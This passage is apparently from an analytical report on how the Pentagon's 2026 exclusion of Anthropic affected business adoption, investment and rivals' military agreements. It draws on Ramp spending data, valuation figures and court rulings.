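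Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of US daily users among seven leading chatbot apps had fallen from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February 2026. Google's Gemini gained the most, doubling its share to about 25 per cent. At the time, Google supplied the only chatbot on GenAI.mil, so the public was evidently not avoiding every company that worked with the military.

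### Business customers before and after the ban

Ramp's data give the clearest comparison of the two companies' business customers before and after February 2026. The table shows the percentage of businesses on Ramp that paid each company. Many paid both.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3 | 35.8 | OpenAI ahead by 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 19.5 | 35.9 | OpenAI ahead by 16.4 |
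| February | 24.4 | about 35 | OpenAI ahead by about 10 |
| March | 30.6 | 35.2 | OpenAI ahead by 4.6 |
| April | 34.4 | 32.3 | Anthropic ahead by 2.1 |
| May | 41 | 39 | Anthropic ahead by 2 |
| July | almost 44 | about 40 | Anthropic ahead by about 4 |
| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | Anthropic ahead by 4.2 |

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gives the October 2025 figures, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives those for April 2026. The May and July figures come from Kitson (2026), *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Both companies' shares rose by almost 7 points between April and May, just after OpenAI's had fallen by 2.9 points. That looks more like a change in Ramp's sample or method than a sudden increase in customers, so the gap between the companies is more reliable than the percentages.

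In March, the first full month after the ban, Anthropic gained 6.3 points, its largest gain yet. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that the government's threat had lost credibility. The figures show that businesses in general did not abandon Anthropic, but they can't establish that the ban was harmless, because Anthropic was already growing faster every month.

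Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January and 4.9 in February, almost all of it before the ban. If it had gained another 4.9 points in March, it would have reached 29.3 per cent, so the actual figure of 30.6 would suggest that the dispute helped slightly. If its monthly gain had kept growing by about 2 points, it would have reached 31.4 per cent, so 30.6 would suggest that the dispute hurt slightly. The data don't show which trend Anthropic would have followed without the dispute.

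Other things were changing at the same time. More businesses were buying AI overall, with the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for it rising from 47.6 per cent in February to 50.4 per cent in March. Anthropic had begun the year with "multiple viral products", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). Kitson notes that businesses often change suppliers when a better model appears, so new customers drawn by a good release could easily hide the loss of some nervous ones.

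Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested that Anthropic had also become "cool", and pointed to the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The backlash may have helped Anthropic in March and April, but it can't explain February's large gain, because OpenAI announced the agreement on the evening of 27 February. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic was by then already winning about 70 per cent of its contests with OpenAI.

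In January, about 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, so most of Anthropic's early growth did not come from customers leaving OpenAI. Switching later became more common. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Customers who switch so easily could also leave Anthropic quickly in response to government action or a better model.

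The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's count omits free tools and AI built into other software, and doesn't measure how heavily a business uses what it buys. Many of Ramp's customers are technology companies, and the count misses large corporations that use other expense systems, probably including the biggest military contractors. But Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in March on one measure in the index of business AI use from Okta, which manages employees' log-ins, so the general trend does not depend on Ramp alone.

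The June export controls had no visible effect on Anthropic's lead, which widened between May and July even though Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. OpenAI grew faster for part of the third quarter, which Kharazian attributed to its popularity with developers, Fable's high cost and Fable's strict rules on data storage. Those rules are part of Anthropic's protection against misuse and should reassure the government, but they may have put off some customers. By October, Anthropic's lead was about the same as in July.

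### Investors and staff

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors had good reason to worry in March. Estrada (2026), in *Can Anthropic’s CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, reported that Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the designation might create difficulties for the company. By early June, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*.

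The ban therefore did not cut Anthropic off from capital, but it may have made capital more expensive. Between February and the later round, the valuation rose 2.5-fold while run-rate revenue more than tripled, so the price investors paid fell from about 27 times run-rate revenue to about 21 times. Political risk could explain part of that fall, but investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows.

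The June shutdown raised a different concern, because the government had now stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models to anyone. Four days later, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that "the government can shut it down". Anthropic still filed publicly for its share offering in October. Measuring any discount would require a similar company that had not fought the government, and OpenAI and xAI differ from Anthropic in too many other ways.

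Good relations with the administration also carry a political risk. Kharazian wrote in November that investors had lowered their valuation of SpaceX's AI business because of Elon Musk's ties to President Trump, after Democrats won elections that month. He thought the reaction was probably excessive, since he saw no sign that businesses would stop buying xAI's products.

There is much less evidence on recruitment. Anthropic's refusal could attract researchers who share its objections and put off people who want to do classified work. Its filing lists employees among the groups that might think worse of the company because of the government's actions, but gives no evidence that they do. Some OpenAI employees protested against the new agreement. To show an effect, a company would have to disclose how many people accepted its job offers, and how many left for competitors, before and after February.

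### What OpenAI, Google and xAI gained

The ban opened a market that Anthropic had largely had to itself. The three rivals' gains in access are well documented, but their revenue gains are mostly forecasts.

| Company | Documented | Expected or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classified agreement in February, engineers in military commands, use in Maven, place on GenAI.mil from 31 August | Large follow-on contracts, a higher valuation |
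| Google | Only model on GenAI.mil until 31 August, classified agreement announced in May | Later sales to people who learned to use AI with Gemini |
| xAI | Classified agreement in February, use in Maven, place on GenAI.mil from 31 August | Commercial growth because of its military work |

Google's gain in users through GenAI.mil is the largest on record, but it began almost three months before the ban. The dispute kept Claude off the platform. Google would probably have faced a strong competitor there sooner if the talks with Anthropic had succeeded.

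TBR predicted in the spring that OpenAI would become the "default frontier-model substitute" for defence buyers. It expected only a modest gain in revenue at first, since a $200 million agreement was 0.8 per cent of OpenAI's reported run-rate of $25 billion. TBR was partly right about substitution, because Maven's users moved to newer versions of ChatGPT, though some used Grok. Larger orders have yet to appear in public records.

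Security approval may be worth more than these early payments. Anthropic had a long head start on classified networks, but its rivals closed most of the gap within months once the Pentagon wanted them to. If the Pentagon lifted the designation, Anthropic would have to compete with models that staff already use and engineers have connected to military systems. The rivals' entry into classified work is probably the most lasting change in the companies' positions, although it affects only a small part of their business.

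A government contract can also give a developer valuable data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared Chinese facial-recognition companies whose police customers had many surveillance cameras with those whose police customers had few. The companies with access to more data later produced more commercial software. OpenAI should benefit less because it does not train its models on GenAI.mil data, but it can still learn which military tasks its models do badly.

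xAI made the fastest commercial progress. Fewer than 2 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid it in February, compared with 6.3 per cent in October. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and plentiful computing power. Military approval might have reassured some buyers, but most of them were probably looking for a cheaper programming tool.

Palantir had more at stake than any of the developers. TBR reports that Palantir earned $2.4 billion from governments in 2025, about 54 per cent of its revenue. Replacing Claude took some work, but Palantir remained central to the Pentagon's systems. A company that depends so much on government sales could hardly have refused the order the way Anthropic refused the contract term.

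### Whether rivals dropped their restrictions

In theory, punishing one supplier should make the others more willing to accept the government's terms. Suppose a developer values a restriction at 20 and expects to lose 3 in other business if it drops the restriction. Federal work is worth 12, and the penalty for refusing would be 45. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of the penalty, accepting the terms is worth 12 + 4.5 = 16.5, less than the 23 it would give up, so it refuses. If seeing a competitor punished raises its estimate to 50 per cent, accepting is worth 12 + 22.5 = 34.5, and it drops the restriction.

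An exclusion also has the opposite effect, because it leaves the government with fewer suppliers, and those that remain can ask for better terms. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a similar effect among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and adding teams can increase the danger. Removing one could therefore ease the pressure on the rest. The model captures only the effect of competition, since it concerns a race to invent something and includes no government that punishes refusal.

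The companies' actual terms changed in this order:

| Company | Before 27 February 2026 | After Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 | Accepted "all lawful purposes" with three red lines, then strengthened the surveillance limits on 2 March |
| Google | Dropped its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025 | Joined the May agreements for "lawful operational use" |
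| xAI | Agreed to classified work earlier that week | Joined the same May agreements |

Most of the changes that loosened the companies' positions came before the Pentagon excluded anyone, so the exclusion can't have caused them. OpenAI and Google changed their general policies one to two years earlier, and xAI reached its agreement days earlier. Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, and withdrew it when competition for military work was growing.

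OpenAI's classified agreement is the most likely example of Anthropic's exclusion changing another company's position, but OpenAI announced it within hours of the exclusion, so the talks must have begun earlier. Both sides already knew that Hegseth had demanded an "any lawful use" term in January, and OpenAI may also have known that he had threatened Anthropic. The demand and the threat could have influenced OpenAI even without the exclusion. The only clear change to the agreement's terms afterwards made them stricter, because users and employees had objected to the first version. Anthropic's exclusion therefore made it riskier for OpenAI to look too accommodating.

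The exclusion may still have discouraged companies from asking for new restrictions. Such an effect is hard to detect because a company that decides not to ask leaves no refused request to find. The District Court's finding on motive makes the effect plausible. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". The shared wording of the May agreements is consistent with the effect, but the January order required that wording anyway.

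Drafts of the agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI would help settle whether the exclusion changed the companies' positions. If a company asked for a limit in early February and dropped the request in March, the exclusion would be a likely reason. The public has seen only parts of OpenAI's terms and very little of the others'. Fear did not stop all objections from the industry. Suppliers objected to a similar term in the civilian contract rule that spring, and the General Services Administration removed it.

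### Investment and the government's freedom to choose

Critics of the exclusion worry most about its effect on companies that have not yet had a dispute with the government. The Congressional Research Service reports that trade groups warned of "a chilling effect on U.S. innovation". Former defence officials, academics and technology policy leaders wrote to Congress that the result was "not a marketplace any serious entrepreneur or investor can build around". Anthropic called the designation "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government".

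The appeals court's ruling in September increased these fears. CCIA, the trade association that supported Anthropic, argues that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" in procurement. A supplier that openly enforces its licence terms could now meet the legal definition of a risk. Investors would have to consider whether a dispute might lead to exclusion as well as the loss of a contract.

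Supporters of the Pentagon see its decision as an ordinary choice by a customer with unusual responsibilities. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the court affirmed that the military does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. President Trump made a constitutional version of this argument in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

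Anthropic's success gives this side a good argument. A developer can evidently refuse the Pentagon's terms, lose the work and prosper elsewhere, so the government's insistence on those terms does not stop anyone from building an AI company. A clear rule also helps investors, because a start-up that knows from the beginning that the Pentagon will demand the right to any lawful use can decide whether to enter that market before spending money on it.

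But the government's freedom to choose its suppliers does not explain why drug companies and financial firms asked to pause their contracts with Anthropic. They were not buying Claude for the Pentagon, and neither designation required them to stop using it in their own work. Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis, but such statements can frighten customers long before a court corrects them. The government could still choose its suppliers and cause much less of this harm if it stated the limits of an exclusion on the day it announced it.

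So far the large developers show little sign of retreating from federal work, and Anthropic itself kept selling to civilian agencies. But these are the companies best able to survive a dispute. A small company that earned most of its revenue from military contractors could fail within months of a designation, well before an appeals court ruled on it. Its investors would probably urge it to accept the government's terms immediately.
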